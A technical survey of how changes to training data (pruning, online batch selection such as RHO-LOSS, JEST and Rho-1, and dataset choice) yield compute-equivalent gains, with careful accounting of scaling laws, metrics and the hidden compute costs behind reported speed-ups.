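# Small changes to training data that produce large capability gains: pruning, ordering and dataset choice

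## What counts as a jump in capability, and how it is measured

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as text for a language model or labelled photographs for an image classifier. The standard way to get a better model is to build a larger one, collect more examples and use more computing power ("compute") for training. Researchers have also reported gains from changing only the examples. They remove part of the dataset, sort it, or replace one collection of web pages with another, and report that the resulting model is as good as one that would otherwise have needed several times the compute. The claim at issue is that a minor change to training data can improve a model by a multiple rather than the expected few per cent, and that nobody extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted the improvement.

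Researchers disagree about how large the gains from better data are. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data has "utterly dwarfed" most improvements to algorithms in recent years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down a decade of efficiency gains by source. They found estimates in earlier literature that data selection contributed at most a factor of three, but left it out of their totals because they thought the figure was too uncertain. These two positions are hard to compare without a common unit.

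### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. In pretraining, the long and expensive first phase, it does this over billions or trillions of tokens. The loss measures the error of those predictions, and lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 11%. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes compute. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, usually on a far smaller dataset,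 to bring out particular skills.

Loss falls with scale in a surprisingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in compute across eight orders of magnitude:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Because the exponent is small, progress by scale alone takes a lot of compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05} \approx 0.966$, a cut of 3.4%.

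### The compute multiplier

Running the same formula backwards gives the unit, a compute multiplier, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without the change, to reach the same performance. Much of the literature calls it the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train one model the ordinary way with compute $C$ and a second with the same compute plus the change, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate $C'$, the compute that the ordinary method would need to match the second model. The multiplier is $C'/C$.

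Suppose a change to the data cuts the loss by 5%. The compute multiplier $k$ that would give the same cut satisfies $k^{-0.05} = 0.95$, so $k = 0.95^{-20} \approx 2.8$. The change is therefore equivalent to nearly tripling the compute. A 1% cut is equivalent to using 1.22 times the compute (Kaplan and colleagues give the same 22% increase), and a 10% cut is equivalent to using more than eight times the compute.

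Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains that with a multiplier of 2, a coding score that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He writes that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10. Under the scaling law above, those correspond to reductions in loss of roughly 1%, 3.4% and 11%. The idea is older than the name. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defined "effective compute" as the compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012, with no other improvements, until they matched those of 2018.

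The multiplier is useful but less reliable than its decimal places suggest, because it depends heavily on the exponent. If loss fell as compute to the power -0.10, the same 5% cut would be equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute, and Gundlach and colleagues note that later work found errors in Kaplan's exponents. The multiplier also depends on whether the formula allows for a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so some of the loss can never be removed, and Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 before fitting anything. With that floor, a model at a loss of 2.5 has only 0.6 of removable loss, and a 5% cut in the total removes about a fifth of it.

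The size of a measured gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning one language model on one set of carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. Loss can also mislead when the training data changes, because simple text is easier to predict than difficult text. A model trained and tested on children's stories would have a low loss without being any more capable, so losses should be compared only when both models are tested on the same held-out text.

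### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People call a result a jump, or a discontinuity, when they mean quite different things.

- A **large multiplier at fixed compute** is a comparison between two training runs, one with the change and one without.
- A **trend break** is a comparison with history: progress in one step equal to many years of earlier progress on the same measure.
- A **threshold effect** is a sharp change in the result when someone varies an input smoothly, for instance the share of training tokens that comes from one source, and it passes a critical value.

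None of these implies the others. For example, a data change can have a large multiplier without breaking any trend. According to a guess in a post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with very wide error bars. At that rate, a multiplier of 3 is equivalent to about six months of ordinary progress.

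A trend can also break without any single large improvement. If a company saves up five improvements of 1.6 times each and releases them in one model, outsiders will see a roughly tenfold step, provided the gains multiply. The combined gain is often smaller than that product. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of changes to architecture and training whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, and measured a combined gain of 7.9 times.

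Threshold effects can be trivial by either of the other standards. A model might fail to learn the facts in a small collection of documents until they exceed a certain share of the training mix, and then learn them quickly, while its loss on everything else barely moves. That would be a real discontinuity, but the multiplier would be about 1 on any general test. Conversely, a filter for web pages might give steadily better models as it gets stricter, with no critical value, and still reach a multiplier of 3.

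### How a metric can produce a jump

Some apparent thresholds come from how models are scored. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined "emergent abilities" as abilities that are absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric.

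The argument is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
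| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Going from 50% to 70% per token is a lot of learning, and it hardly shows in the middle column. Going from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. The right-hand column, computed from the same answers, falls steadily all the way down. A small test set makes things worse: on 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.6% will more often than not score zero and look as if it cannot do the task at all. (Tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, but the shape of the curve survives.)

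They tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. With exact-match scoring, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in large models. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth, and when they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also deliberately produced "emergence" in small image models by scoring an ordinary reconstruction error as pass or fail at a cutoff they chose.

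That is good evidence that a metric can create a jump, but weaker evidence that metrics create all of them, which Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't claim. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, denies that the abilities "evaporate" in Schaeffer and colleagues' plots, and objects that their analysis of BIG-Bench set a very high bar for counting a case as emergent.

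Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pretrained more than 30 models on one fixed corpus and plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. Performance on eight improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The threshold remained when they scored the examination questions by the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, which is a continuous measure. It was less clear with a second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), which improved faster below 2.2 but had already been improving above it. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement need not reflect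 any progress on the task. That may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the models were making gradual progress that the accuracy score didn't detect.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition, identical except for the random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training), fell into separate clusters of success and failure. The clusters remained under a continuous error measure, so some jumps reflect real differences between models and not only the choice of metric. A claim that a capability appears at a threshold still needs support from a continuous score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts.

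The compute multiplier largely avoids this artefact, which is a strong reason to prefer it to percentage points. It depends on how much compute the ordinary method needs to reach the same score, so if exact-match accuracy and per-token accuracy rise together, both give the same multiplier. This advantage disappears when the baseline score stays at zero, because there is then no way to estimate what more compute would have done.

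### What a claimed gain has to survive

Training runs are noisy and involve many adjustable choices, so a careless comparison can show a multiplier of 2 even when the data is no better. A claimed gain from data therefore needs several controls.

Measuring a gain from data selection requires a tuned random baseline. If someone keeps the best-scoring 30% of a dataset, the scoring method should be compared with a random 30%, trained for the same number of steps. If a researcher tries twenty learning rates with the new data but runs the baseline once at a default setting, the comparison also measures the effect of tuning. The definition used by Davidson and colleagues already requires the baseline to make the best use of its compute, but researchers can easily put less effort into tuning the method they hope to beat. Both sides also need several random seeds. A 1% difference in loss is equivalent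 to 22% more compute, so even slight luck can look like a modest improvement. Where outcomes cluster, as they did in the addition experiments, comparing one lucky run with one unlucky run can suggest a very large improvement.

The two sides must also use equal compute, including the compute used to choose the data. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, and that running it without training takes about $2N$. Suppose a method scores ten tokens for every one it keeps, using a model as large as the one in training. Selection then takes $20N$ for each token trained on, which raises the total from $6N$ to $26N$. Even if the method has a multiplier of 3, selection uses more compute than the method saves. With a scoring model a hundredth of the size, selection adds only about 3%. Reusing a selected dataset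 complicates the accounting, because several training runs then share the compute used to select it.

The same problem arises when a larger model writes or labels the training data. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a compact language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of BERT's training compute. Anyone who has to train BERT first saves no compute, so the more than thirtyfold reduction applies only to those who already have it.

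Test questions must stay out of any model's training data, but leakage is a particular risk when the change being tested is to the data. A filter that favours pages resembling exam questions will also favour pages containing the actual questions, and the resulting gain comes from memorisation. Removing exact copies solves only part of the problem, because a dataset can closely match one benchmark's style without containing any of its questions. Scores on several unrelated tests, and loss on ordinary held-out text, help show whether a gain extends beyond that benchmark.

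Finally, the gain has to appear at more than one model size, because a multiplier can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the older LSTM, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Gains can also shrink. The Epoch AI post quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) sorts algorithmic advances by whether they help at every scale or only with a lot of compute, but it treats the data as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection experimentally either, so neither study shows whether a multiplier from better data grows,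 stays the same or shrinks as models get larger.

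## Discarding most of an image dataset

Under a power law, cutting an image classifier's error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, partly because most new photographs resemble ones that the model already classifies correctly. Data pruning means scoring the examples in a fixed dataset and discarding such redundant ones before training. Most changes to data are supposed to provide a compute multiplier, which shifts the scaling curve sideways without changing its shape. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued that pruning with a good enough score can change that shape, so that error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. Going from 3% to 2% would then take only a few more well-chosen examples. The mathematics still holds, but the experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards, and their gains were much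 more modest than the theory might suggest.

### A perceptron that learns from hard examples

The theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier. It multiplies each of an input's $N$ numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. The weights define a flat boundary, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ labels $P$ random inputs $x$ by the rule $y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the rule from those examples. The student's error rate on new inputs is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees, so at 18 degrees it gets 10% of them wrong.

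Pruning then takes four steps:

1. Train a probe, which is a student trained only briefly, on all $P$ examples. Its weights are $J_{\text{probe}}$.
2. Compute the margin of each example, $m = y\,(J_{\text{probe}} \cdot x)$. An example close to the probe's boundary has a small margin and counts as hard.
3. Keep the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on those $fP$ examples.

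Sorscher and colleagues calculated the new student's error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random datasets. They worked in the limit where $N$ and $P$ are very large and only their ratio matters. This ratio is $\alpha_{\text{tot}} = P/N$ for the whole pool and $\alpha_{\text{prune}} = f\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ for the pruned set. With 200 weights and 2,000 examples, $\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ is 10. If $f = 0.3$, the student trains on 600 of those examples, and $\alpha_{\text{prune}}$ is 3. Simulations with 200 weights closely matched the calculated curves.

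Suppose first that the probe agrees perfectly with the teacher. Without pruning, the error $\varepsilon$ falls as the inverse of the dataset size:

$$\varepsilon \propto \alpha^{-1}$$

If a researcher always keeps the same fraction, say the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the same inverse law, because a fixed fraction corresponds to a fixed band around the boundary. For these inputs, the hardest 20% lie within about 0.25 standard deviations of it. Once the student has located the boundary much more precisely than that, most of the examples in the band are easy again and teach it little. To avoid this, the researcher has to narrow the band by making $f$ smaller as the pool grows. The error then falls at least exponentially in $\alpha_{\text{prune}}$, because each additional example still gives the student a roughly constant amount of information about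 where the boundary is.

Keeping the hardest examples works best only when data is plentiful. With a small pool, a student trained on the hardest examples does worse than one trained on a random sample of the same size, and it is better to keep the easiest. Easy examples lie far from the boundary and show its rough direction, which the student needs before hard examples can do much to help it place the boundary exactly. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch between easy and hard examples when they trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on pruned subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

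The theory is quite sensitive to imperfections in the probe, and real probes are imperfect. A probe 10 degrees off the teacher misclassifies about 5.6% of inputs. Examples on its boundary are not on the teacher's, so stricter pruning eventually stops bringing the kept examples closer to the teacher's boundary. With plenty of data, keeping less than 24% of the pool brings no further gain. For a probe 20 degrees off, which misclassifies 11% of inputs, that minimum rises to 46%. Below the minimum, error falls as a power law again instead of exponentially.

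### What the exponential curve counts

The dataset size on the curve is the number of examples kept, so it excludes discarded examples, which also had to be collected and scored. Because the fraction kept, $f$, has to keep shrinking along the curve, the full pool grows much faster than the kept set.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a closely related model and measures error against the size of the whole pool. A linear classifier trained with squared error on all $P$ examples has an error of order $\sqrt{N/P}$. The best pruning strategy keeps only the $2N$ hardest examples and reduces the error to order $N/P$, which is a large improvement but still a power law. With $N = 1{,}000$, the strategy keeps 2,000 examples whether the pool holds 100,000 or 10 million, but the error is about a hundred times lower with the larger pool. A plot of error against examples kept would show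 this as a vertical drop, steeper than any exponential, although all of the improvement would come from collecting a hundred times more data.

Pruning is also not always needed to reach the faster rate. Sorscher and colleagues train their student with a different rule, which finds the boundary with the widest possible margin, and its error falls as $1/P$ even on unpruned data. The $\sqrt{N/P}$ rate is typical of losses such as squared error, so pruning in Dohmatob's model partly makes up for a training rule that uses data inefficiently.

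Using a perfect probe also assumes that the answer is already known, because the probe is the teacher. The choice of examples passes some of that knowledge to the student, which Sorscher and colleagues say is why their curve falls even faster than an exponential. In an extreme case of their calculation, the pool is infinite and every chosen example lies at one ideal distance from the boundary. The student then recovers the teacher exactly, however few examples it has per weight. They note that this result has no practical consequence, but it shows how much information the selection of examples can give the student.

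Counting only the kept examples can still be reasonable. The size of the pool matters less if photographs are almost free and training is expensive. A score that needs no labels would also let a company pay people to label only the images it keeps. Sorscher and colleagues proposed "foundation datasets", which would be pruned once and used to train many models, so the scoring would not have to be repeated for each model.

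Scoring took a lot of compute for training a single model, even on small datasets. Scoring CIFAR-10 involved training ten probes for 20 epochs (passes through the dataset) each, and each final model was then trained for 200 epochs. If the probes are as large as the final model, scoring takes as much compute as training that model on the full dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, scoring takes twice as much because the probes ran for 40 epochs.

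### Pruning real photographs

A deep network has no flat boundary from which to measure a margin, so researchers use other measures of difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Three are especially relevant here:

- **EL2N** trains several networks for a few epochs and averages the size of their errors on each image.
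- **Memorization** measures how much likelier a model is to give an image the right label when that image was in its training set. A high score means that the other images don't teach the model enough to classify this one.
- **Prototype scores** need no labels. A network that learned from unlabelled images turns each photograph into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups similar lists into clusters, and the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Typical images count as easy and odd ones as hard.

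The comparison used ResNet-50 networks, which have about 25 million parameters. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. A model trained on all of ImageNet reached 90.8%. "Misclassification count" in the table is a score based on how many of ten different models get an image wrong.

| Score used for pruning | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
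|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Prototypes, no labels | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| EL2N, 20 models | 90.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| Misclassification count | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |

Training on the 80% of ImageNet selected by the best scores gives roughly the same accuracy as training on all of it. Most of the other scores, including several that had done well on small datasets, do not match the full dataset's accuracy. Earlier work had used EL2N to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, but no score allowed comparable pruning on ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images. The differences between scores are also small compared with the variation between training runs of the same model,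 which is about half a point either way. This variation probably explains why EL2N appears to do better with 70% of the data than with 80%.

Linear interpolation between the results for a random 80% and the full dataset suggests that a random sample would need to contain about 96% of ImageNet to match the 80% chosen by memorization score. That is roughly 1.2 times as much data and, with a fixed number of epochs, 1.2 times the compute. When 60% is kept, the same calculation gives about 1.15. Neither figure includes the compute needed for scoring, which Sorscher and colleagues call prohibitive for memorization. The prototype score takes far less compute and is almost as good at 80%, which may be the most useful practical result in the paper.

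Even this modest gain depended on correcting for class imbalance. Pruning by any of the scores made the classes less balanced, because in some classes nearly all the images count as easy and a strict cutoff removes most of them. The researchers therefore guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had if they had pruned all classes equally. Accuracy was worse without this minimum.

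Accuracy after pruning also depends on training time. In a test of the prototype score without class balancing, a model trained on 80% of ImageNet reached 90.2% accuracy when it ran for the usual number of epochs, and 90.5% when it took as many training steps as the full dataset would need. Restoring about half of the missing steps gave the full benefit and still saved roughly 10% of the compute.

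The evidence that pruning changes the shape of the curve comes from separate experiments that varied both the size of the initial pool and the fraction kept. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law in the number of examples kept. The most detailed test was on SVHN, where the researchers trained 300 extra models near the best achievable curve and found that an exponential fitted it much better than a power law. When they replaced the 40-epoch probe with one trained for four epochs, error followed a power law again, as the theory predicts for a poor probe. But according to the description of the ImageNet scaling runs, every model was trained for the same number of steps, whatever the size of its dataset. If so, those curves show savings in data but not in compute.

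Pruning worked much better when the model had already been trained on a lot of data. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (an image network built on the same architecture as language models) on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, worked as well as using the whole set or better. This fits the theory, since a pretrained model doesn't need easy examples to learn the basics. However, the result applies only to pruning the fine-tuning data, which is a tiny part of all the data used to train such a model.

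### Can random pruning do better?

Ayed and Hayou (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, arguing that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains and therefore cannot beat the power law. They tested three scores, each computed after one or five epochs, with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When less than about 30% of the data remained, all three scores did worse than random selection, though one came close when computed after one epoch.

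Ayed and Hayou attribute this to the strict cutoff, which removes whole regions of the data that collecting more examples doesn't bring back. They prove that if the network is large enough, the score uses the labels and the kept fraction is small enough, the error stays above what random pruning would achieve, even with unlimited data. They illustrate this with a simulation that assigned labels partly at random, so an input far inside the "yes" region occasionally got a "no". Scores such as EL2N rank examples by the size of the model's error, and these examples have the largest errors. When they kept only the top 20%, most of the remaining labels on each side of the boundary were the reverse of the usual ones.

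This is consistent with the perceptron theory. The proof about scores that use labels applies only if some inputs could receive either label, and the teacher in Sorscher and colleagues' model never makes a mistake. Ayed and Hayou also keep the number of parameters fixed while the dataset grows. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover both growing together, the case Sorscher and colleagues analyse. One of Ayed and Hayou's experiments agrees with the theory. With a million examples labelled by a clean linear rule, pruning beat the power law once there was enough data. With nonlinear or noisy rules, it failed when they kept only 10% or 20% of the examples.

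The CIFAR results are also compatible with the perceptron theory, which predicts that training on hard examples works worse than training on random ones when data is scarce, and that strict pruning is pointless with a crude probe. A network trained for one epoch is a crude probe, and 30% of CIFAR-10 is only 15,000 images. But the theory doesn't give a way to calculate in advance how many images count as scarce for a ResNet, so this explanation is after the fact.

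The two papers disagree mainly about whether labels are clean and probes accurate in practice. Ayed and Hayou seem to be right that they often aren't. Large collections of photographs contain wrong labels, and the more strictly an error-based score selects examples, the larger the share of mislabeled ones. They suggest reserving part of the data budget for randomly chosen examples and giving those more weight in training. In the noisy simulation, with 10% of the budget reserved this way, the model needed only a third to a half as much data as random pruning did to reach the same error. Random pruning still did better when they kept only a tenth of the pool.

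### What later work finds

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to labels that may be wrong. They simulated small and large pools, each with accurate and inaccurate labels, and compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random sample. The full dataset worked best in three of the four cases, and strict pruning worked best only when the pool was large and the labels were accurate. This helps explain how the two earlier papers could each have found what they did.

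A further experiment tested the idea on ImageNet with a vision transformer, using labels generated by another model. When the labelling model had trained on 160,000 images, keeping the easy examples worked better. When it had trained on 1.2 million, keeping the hard examples worked better, and the result came close to training on the true labels. The experiment changed the amount of data and the quality of the labels at the same time, so it can't show which caused the switch. It also fixed the number of training steps, so the pruned sets saved no training compute.

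Dohmatob's 2026 analysis gives another reason for caution about pruning when data is scarce. Keeping an intermediate share of the easiest examples is best if the pruning direction is very accurate, but it is better to prune nothing if the direction is noticeably off.

Dohmatob and colleagues' evidence on language models comes from fine-tuning results in other papers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% after training on 59,000 worked solutions and 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected from the same pool, a difference of one question. On the hardest AIME questions, the score was 28% with 1,000 examples and 65% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the model was already good at most of the questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine it, but that it was weak on the hardest ones and needed many more examples.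 That is plausible, but the scores on hard questions come from datasets that differ in source as well as size, and a set of 114,000 examples did worse there than one of 10,000. Neither of these recent papers reports pretraining a language model on pruned data. Developers who discard pretraining text more often filter web pages for quality than for difficulty.

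## Choosing training examples while the model trains

Pruning a dataset before training fixes which examples the model will see, but an example that teaches a model a lot early in training may teach it nothing later. Online batch selection instead chooses examples again at every step. The training program draws a large random batch of candidates, scores them with the current model, and trains on only the best few.

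The obvious way to choose examples is to pick those on which the model's own loss is highest, since a low loss means there is little left to learn. On messy data, this favours mislabelled examples, as pruning by error does. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* by adding a second model.

### Subtracting the loss that training cannot remove

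The second model, called the reference model, trains beforehand on data that the researchers have set aside. Each candidate $x$ with label $y$ then gets the score

$$\text{score}(x, y) = L_{\text{current}}(x, y) - L_{\text{reference}}(x, y)$$

where $L_{\text{current}}$ is the loss of the model in training and $L_{\text{reference}}$ is the loss of the reference model. The second term estimates how much error would remain after good training. Mindermann and colleagues call the difference the reducible holdout loss, and the method RHO-LOSS.

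Suppose the program has to choose two of these four photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, correct label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dress, wrongly labelled "jacket" | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Shawl, correct label | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Windbreaker, partly hidden, correct label | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The program skips the T-shirt because the model already gives the right label a probability of about 90%. The dress has the highest loss of the four, but nothing in the reference data would lead a model to label it a jacket, so the reference model's loss is almost as high and the dress's score is close to zero. The program trains on the shawl and the windbreaker. If it had ranked the photographs by current loss alone, it would have picked the dress and the windbreaker. Once training on more shawls has lowered the model's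 loss on this one to 0.5, its score is only 0.1 and the program skips it too.

The formula comes from asking which example would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it. Bayes' rule turns that reduction into the example's loss under a model trained on everything so far, minus its loss under a model also trained on the held-out data. Computing both losses exactly would mean retraining at every step, so Mindermann and colleagues use a small reference model, trained once on the held-out data alone, in place of the second model. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from their most exact version, but the approximation still seems good enough to be useful. When they gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 random labels, RHO-LOSS reached a final accuracy of 91%, compared with 85% for random selection and 28% for selection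 by highest loss.

### What the reported speed-ups leave out

Two later methods use the same difference of losses. JEST applies it to models that match images with captions (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024, *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*). *Rho-1* applies it to the individual tokens of a text (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024). All three papers report large speed-ups, but their figures don't count the same computation.

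| Reported gain | Task and baseline | Scoring by the model in training | Training the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHO-LOSS: 18 times fewer steps | Classifying clothing photographs; random shuffling | Left out | Left out |
| RHO-LOSS: 2.7 times less compute | Same | Included | Included |
| JEST: up to 13 times fewer steps | Matching images and captions; SigLIP, a model trained on 40 billion randomly drawn examples | Left out | Left out |
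| JEST: about 10 times less compute | Same | Included | Left out |
| Rho-1: same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster | Mathematics problems; ordinary training on the same text | No extra pass needed | Left out |

The first two rows come from Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million web photographs with many wrong labels. RHO-LOSS scored ten candidates for each one it kept. Scoring an example takes a forward pass (running the model without updating it), which uses about a third of the computation of training on it, so each step took about 4.3 times the usual computation. An 18-fold reduction in steps would then be about a 4-fold reduction in computation. The measured reduction was 2.7-fold, which also counts training the reference model. (The 18 is an average over five image networks and the 2.7 appears to describe one of them, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.) On clean data the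 gain was smaller even in steps. RHO-LOSS reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 39 epochs, while random shuffling took 79 epochs.

Mindermann and colleagues defend counting training steps by pointing out that extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, while adding machines to the training soon stops helping. This argument is reasonable for a developer who is short of time and has spare machines, but the saving is in time, so it is not a compute multiplier.

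JEST's models learn to tell true image-caption pairs from mismatched ones in the same batch, so the difficulty of a pair depends on the rest of the batch. For example, a model learns more from a photograph of a husky when the batch also contains photographs of wolves than when it contains teapots. JEST therefore builds each batch in 16 chunks, favouring candidates that score well alongside the pairs it has already chosen. It typically keeps 32,768 pairs out of 163,840.

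If a forward pass costs $F$, ordinary training costs $3F$ per example. When JEST keeps $b$ candidates out of $B$, the cost per example kept is

$$F\left(2 + \frac{B}{b}\right)$$

because the program can reuse the forward pass that it has already run on the kept examples. Keeping one in five costs $7F$, or 2.33 times the ordinary amount. This matters a lot in the most direct comparison that Evans and colleagues report. JEST needed 1 billion examples to match a model trained on 3 billion random ones. That is three times fewer steps, but only about 1.3 times less compute. Keeping one candidate in ten reduced the number of examples to 0.67 billion and raised the cost per example to four times the ordinary amount, so the saving in compute was only about 1.1.

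The tenfold saving in compute comes from a variant called Flexi-JEST++, which uses a better reference model. It also scores candidates at low image resolution and trains on half of each batch at low resolution, which reduces the total compute per step to 1.10 times that of ordinary training. Part of the saving comes from the low-resolution training rather than from choosing data, since training partly at low resolution also improved the random baseline at equal compute.

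The comparison with SigLIP also looks better because accuracy rises very slowly with more data. With random batches, going from 4 billion to 40 billion examples raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 76.7%, so any method that adds three points is equivalent to ten times the data. Flexi-JEST++ scored 75.8% on ImageNet, a little short of a three-point gain. It beat SigLIP on average because it was better at retrieving captions and images from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs.

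The reference model for this variant trained on 5 billion examples, more than the 4 billion used for the final model. If both models need the same compute per example, the total is equivalent to ordinary training on about 9.4 billion examples, and the compute saving over SigLIP falls from roughly tenfold to fourfold. Evans and colleagues also assume that the reference model's outputs for every candidate are already stored. If a developer had to compute them afresh for each batch at full resolution, the saving would be about 2.5-fold. Reusing the reference model for many training runs would bring the saving back towards tenfold.

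### Selecting tokens

In Rho-1 the model still reads every token, but some tokens are left out of the training loss. Lin and colleagues first tracked the loss on individual tokens while a small language model trained on web pages about mathematics. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. This suggests that much of an ordinary update goes to tokens from which the model learns little. Rho-1 ranks the tokens in each batch by current loss minus reference loss and trains on the top 60% or 70%.

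The main experiments continued the pretraining of two existing models on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, token selection raised average accuracy on nine sets of test questions from 21.6% to 38.1% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral-7B, a stronger model with 7 billion parameters. The gains shrank to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the larger one when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on 69,000 worked solutions, perhaps because the models had already learned some of this material through token selection.

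Rho-1's reported token counts include only the selected tokens, 9 billion of 15 billion for the small model, although the model has to process the rest as well. The method also requires training a reference model, which starts from the same base model and makes three passes over half a billion tokens, and then using it to score the corpus. If ordinary training uses 15 billion tokens and Rho-1 matches it after processing 1.5 to 3 billion, this extra computation reduces the speed-up from 5–10 times to roughly 3–4 times. Lin and colleagues also point out that their 7-billion-parameter model came close to DeepSeekMath, a specialised mathematics model, with 3% as many training tokens. That percentage excludes the earlier training of their base model, Mistral-7B, which already averaged 52% before the experiment.

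### How much comes from the trusted data

Rho-1's reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics text, some of it written by GPT models. The ordinary run did not use this text at all. Rho-1 did not train on it directly, but its model learned to assign higher probability to the tokens that such text makes easier to predict.

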